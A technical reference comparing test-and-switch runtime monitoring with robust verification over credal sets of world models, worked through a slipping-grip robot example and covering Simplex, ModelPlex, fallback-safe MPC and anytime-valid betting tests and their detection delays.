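# Test-and-switch monitoring compared with verifying safety against a credal set of world models

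## Safety proofs that depend on a world model, and two ways to guard them

Formal verification means proving properties of programs and machines, whereas ordinary testing only samples their behaviour. Engineers of autonomous systems, such as warehouse robots or power-grid controllers, can use it to prove a bound on risk, such as that the system will harm someone in at most one run in a hundred. Such a proof needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the surroundings respond to the system's actions, and that model may be wrong.

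Two designs guard against a wrong model. Under test-and-switch, engineers prove safety for a single model, test that model against incoming data while the system runs, and switch to a more cautious behaviour if the test rejects the model. Under robust verification, they prove safety for every model that the data have not ruled out.

### A robot with an unreliable grip

One small example, invented for this reference, runs through the comparison, and its figures are the text's own arithmetic. A robot carries loads for 1,000 steps. At each step its grip slips with probability p, independently of all other steps, and its sensors register every slip. Three slips in a row drop the load on someone, which counts as harm. The requirement is harm in at most 1% of runs. (A real robot would put the load down after two slips. The example forbids that reaction, so that under normal carrying safety depends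 on p alone.)

The robot can also fall back to carrying the load slowly and close to the floor. In that mode it does one third as much work, and the probability of harm is at most 0.0001 per run for any p up to 0.1. The sensors still count slips, so evidence about p keeps coming in.

### Policy, world model, specification, verifier

Much of the current vocabulary comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" when it comes with a quantitative guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. They trace this scheme back to a problem-solving program that Newell and Simon published in 1961. Their formal definitions, applied to the robot, are as follows.

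A policy is the rule the system uses to choose its actions. Formally, it is a function from the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. "Always carry normally" is a policy, and so is "carry normally until an alarm, then use the fallback". A verifier can therefore, in principle, treat the whole test-and-switch arrangement as one policy.

A world model gives the probabilities of the next state and of what the system will observe, for each state and action. The standard form is a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a probability for each transition under each action. The robot needs only four states: zero, one or two slips in a row, and "dropped". Normal carrying moves it to the next state in that list with probability p and back to zero slips with probability 1 − p. It cannot leave the "dropped"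 state.

A safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. Here the number is the probability that the load has dropped by step 1,000, and it must not exceed 0.01. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a British government research programme, gives a subtler example, in which the probability of harming someone who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing must stay below 0.0001.

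The verifier is the algorithm that computes this number or an upper bound on it. For the robot, it can start with all the probability on "zero slips", apply the transition rule 1,000 times, and read off the probability of "dropped". The robot first reaches three slips in a row at a given step only if that step and the two before it are slips, the step before those is not, and no three slips in a row have come earlier. Each step after the third therefore adds (1 − p)p³, times the probability that no three slips in a row have come earlier, to the total risk. While harm is rare, the total is close to 1,000p³, so doubling p multiplies the risk by about eight.

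| Slip probability p | Average slips in 1,000 steps | Probability of harm per run | Meets the 1% requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.001 | yes |
| 0.02 | 20 | 0.008 | yes |
| 0.0217 | 21.7 | 0.0099 | barely |
| 0.03 | 30 | 0.026 | no |
| 0.05 | 50 | 0.11 | no |

The robot is safe enough under normal carrying only while p stays below about 0.0217.

### Why the proof is conditional

Suppose the engineers estimate p = 0.01 in a dry workshop. The verifier computes a harm probability of 0.001, a tenth of what the requirement allows. The robot then goes to a site where the loads are wet and p is 0.03, and it harms someone in 2.6% of runs. The proof is still correct, because it established only that harm has probability 0.001 if slips are independent and have probability 0.01 at every step. The verifier did not check whether that assumption held.

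A model can have the wrong structure as well as the wrong numbers. Suppose the grip slips with probability 0.3 immediately after a slip, and rarely enough otherwise that the average stays at 10 slips per 1,000 steps. The load would now drop in nearly half of all runs, but checking only the average would not reveal the problem.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model written by an expert may contain oversights and a model learned from data carries statistical noise. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as one research route to safety by design, but says they remain hard to construct.

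*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires the verifier to show that the system satisfies the specification "with respect to the world model". A separate clause in its definition requires the model to cover every future effect that bears on safety, erring on the cautious side where feasible. No calculation inside the model can establish that it meets this requirement. Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right. An explicit assumption can still be false, but people can test it or weaken it.

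They also sketch a correction for model error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that provably meets its specification over n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the robot's 1,000 steps, even an ε of 0.00001 uses up the whole 1% allowance. The formula also fits the robot badly, because the estimate of p is either wrong at every step of the run or at none. There is also no obvious way to estimate ε.

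### Sets of models without probabilities

The formal definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also lets a world model return a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, instead of a single distribution. More generally, a credal set is a set of world models that engineers treat as possible without assigning probabilities among them. In the designs compared here, it contains the models that the data have not ruled out. For the robot, it might contain every value of p between 0.005 and 0.02. Mathematicians usually also require the set to be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. This doesn't change the worst case, because a mixture's harm probability is a weighted average of its members' harm probabilities and can't exceed the highest of them.

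A credal set doesn't assign probabilities to its members, and this can change whether an action passes. Suppose the engineers think p is either 0.01 or 0.03. If they put 80% on 0.01, the average probability of harm is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.026, or about 0.006, and normal carrying passes. If they put the same two values into a credal set, the verifier must use the worse one, which gives a 0.026 probability of harm, and normal carrying fails. Averaging is the better method when the 80% is based on evidence, such as a long record of similar sites, but if the 80% is a guess, the pass depends on that guess.

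*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys the field that has worked most on credal sets, where the near-equivalent term is "uncertainty set". The field starts from the premise that assuming exact knowledge of transition probabilities is often unrealistic. It treats the problem as a game in which the system picks actions and an adversary called nature picks the worst probabilities the set allows.

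A credal set can still fail to contain the true model. Kurečka and colleagues describe an agent that walks along a line of cells, where the model gives each intended move a 0.75 probability of success. They widen that to an interval from 0.65 to 0.85. A wind from the left then raises the probability to 0.95 for moves to the right and lowers it to 0.55 for moves to the left, both outside the interval.

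### The two designs, step by step

In test-and-switch, the engineers choose a single world model, called the nominal model, and prove that the main policy meets the specification under it. They also prove that a fallback is safe under much weaker assumptions. Then they set an alarm level, alpha, and choose a test whose probability of ever rejecting a correct model is at most alpha. For example, the test can place fair bets against the model and raise an alarm when the winnings grow large enough. After deployment, the system feeds each new observation to the test, and the main policy stays in control until an alarm switches control to the fallback.

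In robust verification, most of the work comes before deployment. Engineers use data on the environment to build a credal set, accepting a small probability, the coverage error delta, that the set leaves out the true model. The verifier then computes the highest probability of harm for the proposed policy under any model in the set. If that probability meets the requirement, the system can be deployed with that policy and needs no alarm. Otherwise, the engineers must choose a more cautious policy or gather more data to shrink the set. For the robot, a set that reaches up to p = 0.02 gives a worst-case probability of harm of 0.008, which permits normal carrying. If the set reaches 0.03, the robot has to use the fallback until more data have narrowed the set.

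Older methods also switch to a safe controller, but they use different triggers from test-and-switch. Under the Simplex principle, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adopts for controllers that contain AI components, a monitor tracks the system's state and transfers control when continuing would violate the safety conditions. In a variant that Dalrymple describes, a verifier must certify before every action that a backup controller could still recover afterwards, and the backup takes over if the certificate fails or arrives too late. Both triggers depend on some model of what will happen next, whereas test-and-switch monitors the model itself. In the robot example, a Simplex monitor would react to two slips in a row, while a model test reacts to too many slips overall.

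Dalrymple asked for both guards in his 2024 thesis for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the British funder of the programme. He wanted a bound on unsafe behaviour that holds for every plausible condition of the deployment environment, and run-time checks that incoming data fit the model used in the safety proof. In the rewritten thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann keeps the run-time check and foresees systems in which a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller receive one joint certificate. However, her initial focus is cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, AI capabilities advanced faster than the agency had projected, and it dropped a planned funding round for cyber-physical applications, so evidence from physical machines will probably come more slowly.

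### What the comparison measures

To choose between the designs, a builder needs to know how each affects performance, how much computation it requires, and whether its risk guarantee holds in the real environment.

Lost performance is the useful work the robot fails to do because of the guard. The robot does 1,000 steps' worth of work if it carries normally throughout, and about 333 if it uses the fallback throughout. Test-and-switch loses work whenever the alarm sounds unnecessarily. Robust verification loses work whenever the real p is below 0.0217 but the credal set still contains a p above 0.0217, because the robot then carries slowly when it doesn't need to.

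Both designs need very little computation for the robot. Harm rises with p, so the verifier only has to check the highest value in the interval. That shortcut isn't available for systems with millions of states and uncertain probabilities that interact. Test-and-switch needs only two proofs, one for a single model and one for the fallback, but its test has to run fast enough to keep up with the machine.

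Whether the stated risk holds is the hardest of these to settle, because both designs still depend on assumptions, though weaker ones than "this model is right". Under test-and-switch, harm can occur after the model becomes wrong but before the alarm. That delay may be long. At p = 0.03 the robot slips on average 30 times in a full run instead of 10, so the evidence builds up over hundreds of steps while the main policy stays in control. An alarm also helps only if the fallback works, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, warns that a shared fault in sensing or modelling can disable a safeguard and its fallback together. The robot's own fallback has a similar weakness, because its figure of 0.0001 is unsupported once p exceeds 0.1. Robust verification fails when the true model lies outside the credal set. For example, no set of values for p, however wide,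 includes a grip whose slips come in clusters.

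## Proving safety under one model and preparing the switch

In a test-and-switch system, the fallback deserves the most care because it is the only protection left after an alarm. The conditions it must withstand depend on the choice of nominal model and on which of the proof's assumptions the system checks while it runs.

### Choosing the nominal model and the checks

For the carrying robot, the obvious nominal model is the engineers' best estimate, p = 0.01, which gives a harm probability of 0.001. They could instead use a pessimistic p = 0.02, under which normal carrying still passes with a harm probability of 0.008. A test of p = 0.01 can raise an alarm at a site where p is 0.015, although the harm probability there is only about 0.003 and the robot could have kept carrying. A test of p = 0.02 avoids that unnecessary alarm, but it needs more data to detect that p is really 0.03, because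 records generated under 0.03 look more like those generated under 0.02 than those generated under 0.01. Suppose the engineers keep 0.01.

Their proof assumes that slips have probability p = 0.01 at every step, that they are independent, and that the sensors register all of them. A p below 0.01 contradicts the model but makes the robot safer, so the engineers should test only for too many slips. Independence needs a separate check, such as counting how often two slips fall on consecutive steps. This happens about 0.1 times per run if slips are independent with p = 0.01, and about three times with the clustered slips described earlier. The engineers can't use the slip record to confirm that the sensors register every slip, since a missed slip leaves no trace in it and makes the grip look better than it is. They need a second sensor or regular inspections.

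### From Simplex to an aviation standard

The Simplex architecture, an older form of the switch, pairs an experimental controller with a highly reliable one. According to *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016), Simplex switches to the reliable controller when the experimental one misses its deadlines or violates its specification, and users must verify the reliable controller by some other method.

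Aviation adopted a similar arrangement in ASTM F3269, a standard practice for unmanned aircraft that contain complex functions, such as neural networks. Dauer, Finkbeiner and Schirmer describe a simplified version in *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees*. A safety monitor reads the inputs and outputs of the complex function, and a switch hands control to a recovery function if the complex function misbehaves. The right recovery depends on the phase of flight. For example, the aircraft might open a parachute in cruise, but doing so on a landing approach would be dangerous, so it might instead climb away and try the landing again. During take-off, it might brake.

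Dauer and colleagues therefore prove properties of the monitor's rules, such as that no two recoveries start together. Proving this for the parachute and the second landing attempt requires assuming that the aircraft never tries to land outside its permitted area. They also checked rules written from interviews with aviation experts and found safety-critical errors, including wrong default values and faulty algorithms. So the monitor can also be wrong, and the proof that it is right may depend on a model of the world.

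### Deriving the check from the proof

Mitsch and Platzer object that Simplex and related methods do not check whether the model used in the proof fits the current run. Their method, ModelPlex, uses theorem proving to derive that check from the verified model.

The paper's running example is a water tank with a maximum level m. A controller reads the level x at least every ε seconds and chooses a flow f between −1 (draining) and +1 (filling) litres per second. It may choose only flows that can't overfill the tank before the next reading, which means f ≤ (m − x)/ε. Under this model, the level provably stays between 0 and m.

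The easiest thing to monitor would be the safety condition itself, x ≤ m, but that alarm comes after the tank has overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer check instead whether the model can explain the step from the previous reading to the current one. They give a theorem prover the conjecture that at least one run of the model leads from the old state to the new one. The prover can't settle this in advance, because the answer depends on the readings. It breaks the conjecture into smaller pieces, disposes of whatever always holds, and leaves some plain arithmetic. With x for the old level, x⁺ for the new one and t for the time elapsed, the remainder is:

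- −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, so the controller chose a permitted flow;
- x⁺ = x + f·t, so the water rose or fell as the flow predicts;
- 0 ≤ t ≤ ε, so the controller ran on time;
- x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0, so neither level is negative.

The monitor checks these conditions on each pair of consecutive readings. If the tank starts in a safe state and every pair passes, Mitsch and Platzer's theorem guarantees that every reading is safe. The derivation also helps keep the engineers from forgetting an assumption the proof used, such as the one about running on time.

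The system can check the condition on the flow before the valves move, because that condition concerns the controller's decision. The condition on the water level concerns the physics, so the system can check it only after the water has moved. In a simulated run with readings every two seconds, the controller ordered an unsafe inflow at second 4. The check on its decisions caught the order, and the fail-safe action drained the tank instead. From second 12, a disturbance added 0.05 to the flow. A check on decisions alone would have missed this because the controller's orders were acceptable. The check on the physics caught it at second 14, when the extra water was already in the tank. The tank stayed safe because the disturbance was small.

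Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, prove a recovery theorem for each kind of violation. If the controller makes a bad decision, the fallback can replace it before it takes effect, and the system stays in the region that the proof covers. When the physics violate the model, the theorem assumes that the fallback steps in at the last state that fitted the model, and that the physics follow the model from then on. A real system can't ensure either condition, because it detects the deviation one reading later, and whatever changed the physics may still be there.

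To limit the damage, the system can also check before each action whether it would stay safe until the next reading even if the physics deviated from the model by up to a stated amount. If the tank could receive an extra inflow of up to 0.05 for two seconds, the controller must always leave room for 0.1 more water than it orders. This check requires a bound on the deviation, and Mitsch and Platzer say that without one no controller can guarantee safety between readings.

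A check against an exact model would also raise alarms constantly, since no real tank satisfies x⁺ = x + f·t exactly. Mitsch and Platzer therefore build tolerances into the model for sensor error, clock drift and disturbed flow. A model with these tolerances is already close to a credal set, so the difference between one model and many is smaller in practice than in the definitions.

Allowing for measurement error can delay an alarm. Suppose each reading of another aircraft's constant speed may be off by 0.1. Two readings can then differ by 0.2 even though the speed hasn't changed, so a check that compares only neighbouring readings has to accept any change up to that size. In the 2018 example, the speed drifts for two readings without an alarm, and the check raises one only when a single jump exceeds 0.2. Mitsch and Platzer detect the drift earlier by carrying forward bounds on the true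 speed computed from all readings so far.

For the carrying robot, a ModelPlex check would never raise an alarm about p. It checks whether the model allows the latest step, and a model with p = 0.01 allows a slip at any step, even ten in a row. Only the frequency of slips can be evidence against such a model, so the robot needs a statistical test that combines data from many steps.

### Keeping a recovery plan available

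*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) starts from a different doubtful assumption, that a neural network correctly estimates a robot's position from camera images. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first action, and then plans again.

They treat the network as reliable while its error stays within a chosen bound, and they assume nothing about its output beyond that. If the bound is wide, the robot must drive cautiously all the time, but if it is narrow, the robot often falls back.

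They also define a recovery set of states in which the robot can stay safe indefinitely without the network. For a drone, this could be every state in which it has landed away from a road. At each step the controller computes two plans. One pursues the task. The other must bring the robot into the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, using only sensors that don't depend on the network. It must succeed for any wind within assumed limits and for any true position within the network's error bound. Both plans must begin with the same action, so the robot can still follow the recovery plan after taking it. If the alarm sounds at the next step, the robot carries out the rest of that plan.

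In one simulation, a drone must cross a road without landing on it. The drone first keeps a plan to land on the near side, slows down, and crosses only when it has found a plan that ends on the far side. For comparison, Sinha and colleagues ran a controller that looked for a fallback only after the drone's vision had failed, and the drone crash-landed on the road.

All this depends on the alarm sounding no later than the first step at which the network's error exceeds the bound. To set the alarm threshold, Sinha and colleagues record trial runs in which they know the robot's true position. From each run with a fault, they keep only the anomaly score at the first faulty step. The score can be any signal that tends to rise when the network performs poorly. They choose a threshold at which most of the recorded faults would have triggered the alarm. With 99 recorded faults and a tolerated miss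 rate of 10%, the alarm sounds whenever the current score reaches the tenth-lowest of those scores. Using one score per run matters because scores within a run depend on each other, whereas separate runs are independent.

Their end-to-end theorem puts these parts together. Write r for the tolerated miss rate, N for the number of recorded faults, and D for the distance between the faults in the recordings and the faults in service, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. Then

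P(no safety violation in a run) ≥ 1 − r − 1/(N + 1) − D.

With r = 0.1, N = 99 and D = 0, the bound is 0.89. It assumes that the engineers know the robot's dynamics, disturbances stay within known limits, the remaining sensors are always accurate, and a recovery plan exists at the start. D is zero if the mix of environments stays the same and the engineers collected the recordings with the same controller, using a supervisor that knew the true errors. Otherwise, Sinha and colleagues have no tight bound on D without further assumptions. This is the weak point, because a kind of fault that nobody recorded affects the bound only through D. Strict targets also require many recorded failures. For a total risk of 1%, N must be at least 100.

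This calibration limits missed alarms and requires examples of failure. Testing the nominal model at alarm level alpha instead limits false alarms and needs no examples of failure, but alpha alone does not guarantee how soon the test will detect a wrong model.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on an aircraft taxiing in a photo-realistic flight simulator. They had trained the aircraft's network on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings. In 20 demonstration runs without the method, rain began after 20 seconds, the network's estimates deteriorated at once, and every aircraft left the runway. They then calibrated the alarm on 100 runs in mixed weather and tested it on 900 new ones, with braking to a stop as the fallback. The share of missed faults stayed within the theoretical limit at every tolerance, and false alarms were close to zero for tolerances as small as 5%. At a 10% tolerance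 no aircraft left the runway, and over 80% of those that the fallback stopped would otherwise have done so. These results are good, but the conditions were favourable because the test weather came from the same distribution as the calibration weather. The framework also cannot return to normal operation after an alarm.

Recent successors relax the requirement for a recovery set that engineers have verified in advance. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses AI models to reason over images and text and propose fallback goals during normal operation, then plans a path to one of them once the monitor triggers. Engineers no longer have to write each fallback by hand. However, according to a review, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), the system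 accepts a new fallback as safe if it is not close to a known failure state, which is a much weaker condition than a proof that the robot can stay there. In *CoCoNav* (2026), a robot moving through a crowd checks a main plan and a contingency plan against error bounds that it recalibrates as it goes, and brakes if neither passes. This guarantees a limit on how often the robot comes too close to people in the long run, which is useful in a crowd but differs from a 1% limit on each run.

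### What a fallback must withstand

An alarm is evidence that the nominal model is false, so the fallback's safety proof has to hold under the models that could have caused the alarm, rather than rely on the nominal one.

Suppose the engineers want a faster fallback for the carrying robot and design a second grip that drops the load only after four consecutive slips. Under the nominal p = 0.01, its probability of harm is about 0.00001 per run, a hundredth of the figure for normal carrying. At p = 0.1 it is about 0.09. An engineer who checked this grip only under the nominal model would approve it, but the robot would use it mainly at sites where that model is wrong. Slow, low carrying is the better fallback because its proof covers every p up to 0.1. Setting the load down and stopping would depend on even fewer assumptions, but the robot would do no work.

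A learned fallback can fail in the same way. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) includes a simulated quadcopter that switches to a recovery policy when a learned risk estimate gets too high. The recovery policy picks actions that minimize the same estimate. It had a 50% error rate while the predicted risk stayed low. The researchers suspect that the policy relied on the estimate for inputs unlike those the estimate was trained on.

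The system must also be able to reach the fallback from its current state when the monitor raises an alarm. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) requires this for every action. Its backup controller has a region where it can keep the system safe forever. The main controller may take the system out of that region only if it can supply a sequence of inputs that leads back. At each step, the system simulates the proposed sequence, applies its first input, and stores the rest. If the main controller fails to supply a valid sequence, the system applies the stored one and the backup controller takes over permanently.

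The carrying robot has no such stored route. Suppose that lowering the load takes five steps, during which three slips in a row still drop it on someone. A test that looks for too many slips always raises its alarm right after a slip, because only a slip adds evidence against the model. The robot therefore starts lowering the load with at least one slip already counted. At p = 0.03, the probability of harm during those five steps is about 0.0018, which is 18 times the fallback's probability of harm over a whole run. If lowering took a single step, the robot's probability of harm would be about 0.0009. The risk is far higher when slips cluster. A check that counts pairs raises its alarm just after the second slip in a row, and if the grip then has a 30% chance of slipping again at the next step, that slip drops the load.

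Walking robots face the same problem, with only fractions of a second to act. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026), a learned monitor hands a humanoid over to a balancing policy when it predicts that the robot can't recover, or when its prediction is too uncertain. It raised no false alarms during undisturbed walking or gentle pushes, and it predicted every eventual fall. Under the hardest pushes, the torso hit the ground an average of 0.58 seconds after a confident prediction of failure. That could be enough time to soften a fall, but since 0.58 is an average, some falls must leave less.

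A stored route back may depend on the rejected model. Abate and colleagues compute theirs by simulating the system's dynamics, and Sinha and colleagues also assume known dynamics. This is a serious flaw when the alarm concerns the dynamics, though it does no harm when the alarm concerns a camera. For example, a car's fallback might be to brake to a stop. From 20 metres per second on a dry road, braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres, so the main policy always keeps 40 metres clear. Ice then cuts the braking to 2 metres per second squared, and the monitor correctly rejects the dry-road model. The car now needs 100 metres. The alarm worked and the fallback was good in principle, but the engineers had calculated the 40 metres from the rejected model.

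The remedy is to verify the fallback, and the route to it, under a wide set of models. The car must then keep the distance that the iciest plausible road requires, or drive more slowly. The fallback is usually easier to verify robustly than the main policy, because it is simpler and has less to achieve. However, the main policy must now respect limits that come from the worst model in the set, which reduces the advantage of having a single nominal model.

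Safe stopping is the most common fallback, and it needs the same scrutiny. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), a robot with no acceptable action left first uses a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified offline for every state in its operating envelope. It can also back up to the last state that offered an acceptable action, plan again with more candidates, or call a human operator. Offline verification ensures that the robot can reach the braking fallback, but only while it stays inside the envelope and the brakes behave as the proof assumed.

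According to the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), builders must report a fallback's safe and stopping sets, how much control it has over the machine, its maximum delay, and the sensors it depends on. For the carrying robot, they would report that the alarm depends entirely on the slip sensors, that lowering the load takes five steps, and that the proof for slow carrying covers independent slips with p up to 0.1 but not clustered ones.

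## Choosing the test and estimating how soon it notices a wrong model

The carrying robot's test has to add up weak evidence over hundreds of steps, and the robot needs to check the running total after every step. A betting test suits this because it is anytime-valid, meaning that its alarm level covers the whole run however often the robot checks. An ordinary significance test does not allow such repeated checks. If p really is 0.01 and the engineers count the slips only once, at step 1,000, they will find 16 or more in just under 5% of runs, so rejecting the model at 16 slips respects an alarm level of 0.05. But if they repeat a 5% test after every step, a correct model can be rejected at any of them, and the total probability of a false alarm rises far above 5%.

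### Betting against the model

The test starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. Before each step, it bets all of its wealth on the outcome by assigning a payoff factor to every possible outcome. After the step, it multiplies the wealth by the factor for the outcome that occurred. A bet is fair if the average factor under the model's probabilities is at most 1.

Suppose the engineers suspect that a wet grip slips with p = 0.03. A natural bet divides the probability of each outcome under that suspicion by its probability under the nominal model. A slip then multiplies the wealth by 0.03/0.01 = 3, and a clean step multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. The bet is fair because 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1. The test raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 1/alpha, which is 20 for alpha = 0.05. Three slips within the first 17 steps are enough to raise it. Clean steps reduce the wealth,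 so more slips are needed if they come slowly, and by step 1,000 the alarm takes 21.

Ville's inequality, from 1939, bounds the probability of a false alarm. If the model is correct, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/alpha is at most alpha, even in an endless run. For example, if alpha is 0.05, the threshold is 20. Gamblers who start with 1, accept only fair bets and stop on reaching 20 have an average wealth of at most 1. If more than 5% of them reached 20, their wealth alone would push the average above 1, since no gambler's wealth can fall below zero.

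The argument holds however the test picks its bets, as long as it fixes each one before seeing the outcome. The test may therefore learn from the data and change its bets as it goes. Kurečka and colleagues also prove that, for interval models and somewhat more general ones, any monitor that respects alpha has a betting counterpart that raises its alarm no later on every possible history. Engineers can therefore consider only betting monitors, and the remaining task is to find good bets.

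### Estimating the delay

Wealth is a product of factors, so its logarithm is a sum. Write g for the average logarithm of the factor per step in the real environment, which statisticians call the growth rate. After t steps the logarithm of the wealth is close to t × g, and the alarm comes when that reaches log(1/alpha). This gives the estimate

detection delay ≈ log(1/alpha) / g.

If the robot's p is really 0.03, then g = 0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.0132. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, the alarm comes after roughly 228 steps, by which time the grip has slipped about seven times.

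| Real slip probability p | Growth rate g | Estimated delay in steps | Normal carrying meets the 1% requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0092 | no alarm expected | yes |
| 0.02 | 0.0020 | 1,520 | yes |
| 0.0217 | 0.0039 | 770 | barely |
| 0.03 | 0.0132 | 228 | no |
| 0.05 | 0.0355 | 84 | no |

The delay depends heavily on how wrong the model is and much less on alpha. Cutting alpha from 0.05 to 0.01 lengthens the delay at p = 0.03 from 228 steps to 350. The delay also grows little if the engineers design the bet for the wrong alternative, as long as that alternative is in the right direction. At p = 0.05, the ideal bet would take about 73 steps, and the bet designed for 0.03 takes 84.

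The logarithm matters because a bet with a good average payoff can still be useless. Kurečka and colleagues show this on their windy line of cells, where a move to the right succeeds 95% of the time but the model allows at most 85%. A fair bet that pays about 1.18 on success and nothing on failure has an average payoff of 1.12 there, but the first failed move reduces the wealth to zero, where it stays. With a milder bet that pays 1.1 on success and 0.4 on failure, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.045 per step. If the agent always moves right, the wealth reaches 20 after about 67 steps.

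The estimate is only first-order. The robot's wealth can cross 20 only on a slip, which triples it, so it is between 20 and 60 when the alarm sounds. The average delay at p = 0.03 is therefore between 228 and 311 steps. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) proves that, for bets like the robot's, the error grows no faster than the square root of log(1/alpha). Relative to the estimate, the error is negligible for a tiny alpha but can be large for an alpha of 0.05. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) proves lower bounds on the delay of tests that always reject a wrong model eventually, and constructs tests that match them. These results concern averages, so individual runs can take much longer, though at p = 0.03 fewer than 4% of the robot's runs end without an alarm.

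A negative growth rate doesn't rule out an alarm either. At p = 0.015 the robot is safe enough under normal carrying and the test's wealth shrinks in the long run, but a chance cluster of slips can still push the wealth to the alarm threshold of 20. The probability that this happens in an endless run is between 24% and 36%, according to a formula derived in *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (Clerico, Wegel and colleagues, 2026). Ville's inequality doesn't bound this probability, because p = 0.015 is not the nominal model.

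### When the model goes wrong halfway

So far the model has been wrong from the start. Suppose instead that the grip is dry for the first 500 steps and then gets wet, so that p jumps from 0.01 to 0.03. During the dry half, the test loses a little under 1% of its wealth per step, so by step 500 it typically has about 0.01 left. Growing from there to 20 takes around 580 steps, but only 500 remain in the run.

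Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues avoid this in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) by keeping part of the starting wealth in reserve and using it to open new betting accounts during the run. The total starts at 1 and can't grow on average under a correct model, so Ville's inequality applies unchanged. If the robot's engineers open ten accounts, one every 100 steps, with a tenth of the money in each, the account opened at step 500 has to grow 200-fold to raise the alarm. That takes about 400 steps, so the alarm comes around step 900. The drawback is that when the model is wrong from the beginning, detection takes up to 400 steps instead of 228. For open-ended runs, they suggest making each account's share inversely proportional to the square of its number, so that the reserve never runs out.

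Kurečka and colleagues mention another adaptation, the e-detector, which engineers can build from any betting test to catch a change at an unknown time. Its usual guarantee is weaker, because it limits how often false alarms occur over a long period but not the probability of ever having one.

### Rejecting a whole interval of models

Statistical noise makes a learned model slightly wrong, so a long enough test of it will almost certainly raise an alarm. Engineers may therefore prefer to test an interval, such as "p is at most 0.02". A bet is fair against an interval if its average payoff is at most 1 under every model in the interval. Ville's inequality then bounds the probability of an alarm as long as the real environment's p stays in the interval, even if it changes from step to step.

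Kurečka and colleagues compare two ways to build such bets. The simpler one takes any set of payoffs and divides them by their highest average over the interval. Applied to the robot's factors of 3 and 0.98, this gives 2.94 and 0.96. The resulting bet is fair, but it loses money over time even when p is 0.03. The better one finds the member of the interval closest to the suspected truth and bets on the ratio between them. The closest member to 0.03 is 0.02, so the payoff is 1.5 for a slip and about 0.99 for a clean step. This bet makes money at p = 0.03, but at a rate of only 0.0022 per step, so the alarm takes about 1,350 steps, which is longer than the robot's run. Widening the model to avoid needless alarms has made the test nearly useless against a grip that slips 50% more often than the interval allows.

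Kurečka and colleagues found that, for bets based on prediction scores, the ratio construction was faster than simple division on 77.2% of the runs they compared. It made almost no difference for their own, more flexible bets. Engineers can also build a credal set by running a test against every candidate model and keeping the models it doesn't reject.

### Which observations to bet on

The bet on slips depends only on how many slips occur, so it loses money against the clustered grip described earlier at the same rate as against a correct model. The engineers can add a second bet that they place only in the step after a slip. The nominal model gives a second slip probability 0.01 and they suspect 0.3, so a second slip multiplies the money on this bet by 30 and a clean step multiplies it by about 0.71. Against the clustered grip, this bet needs about four slips to reach the alarm, which takes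 roughly 400 steps. The engineers can put half the money on each bet and add up the two accounts. The half on the original bet then has to grow 40-fold, which raises that bet's delay at p = 0.03 from 228 steps to 280.

Kurečka and colleagues compare how long different bets take to reject a wrong model at alpha = 0.05 on their windy line, which has 13 cells and an agent that chooses to move left 90% of the time.

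| What the bets depend on | Steps to the alarm when the test must learn its bets | Steps with the best fixed setting |
|---|---|---|
| The real probabilities, known in advance (ideal test) | – | 130 |
| Each cell, direction and next cell separately | 2,100 | – |
| Only how probable the model said the outcome was | 1,200 | 650 |
| The coordinates of the agent and the next cell | 350 | 175 |

Transition-wise bets, which treat every cell and direction separately, can in principle detect any mismatch. But the wind is the same everywhere, and these bets require estimating its effect from scratch in each cell. Bets based on coordinates need very few parameters to represent the right-hand neighbour coming up more often than the model predicts, so they can be learned quickly.

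Bets that depend only on the predicted probability come from *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025). They work here because the agent mostly moves left, so a step to the right, the outcome with the lower predicted probability, happens more often than predicted. If the agent instead chooses each direction half the time, these bets fail completely. Moves to the left fail 45% of the time and moves to the right fail 5% of the time, which averages to exactly 25%, the centre of the model's interval. The model is wrong at every step, but a test that doesn't use the direction of the move can't detect the error.

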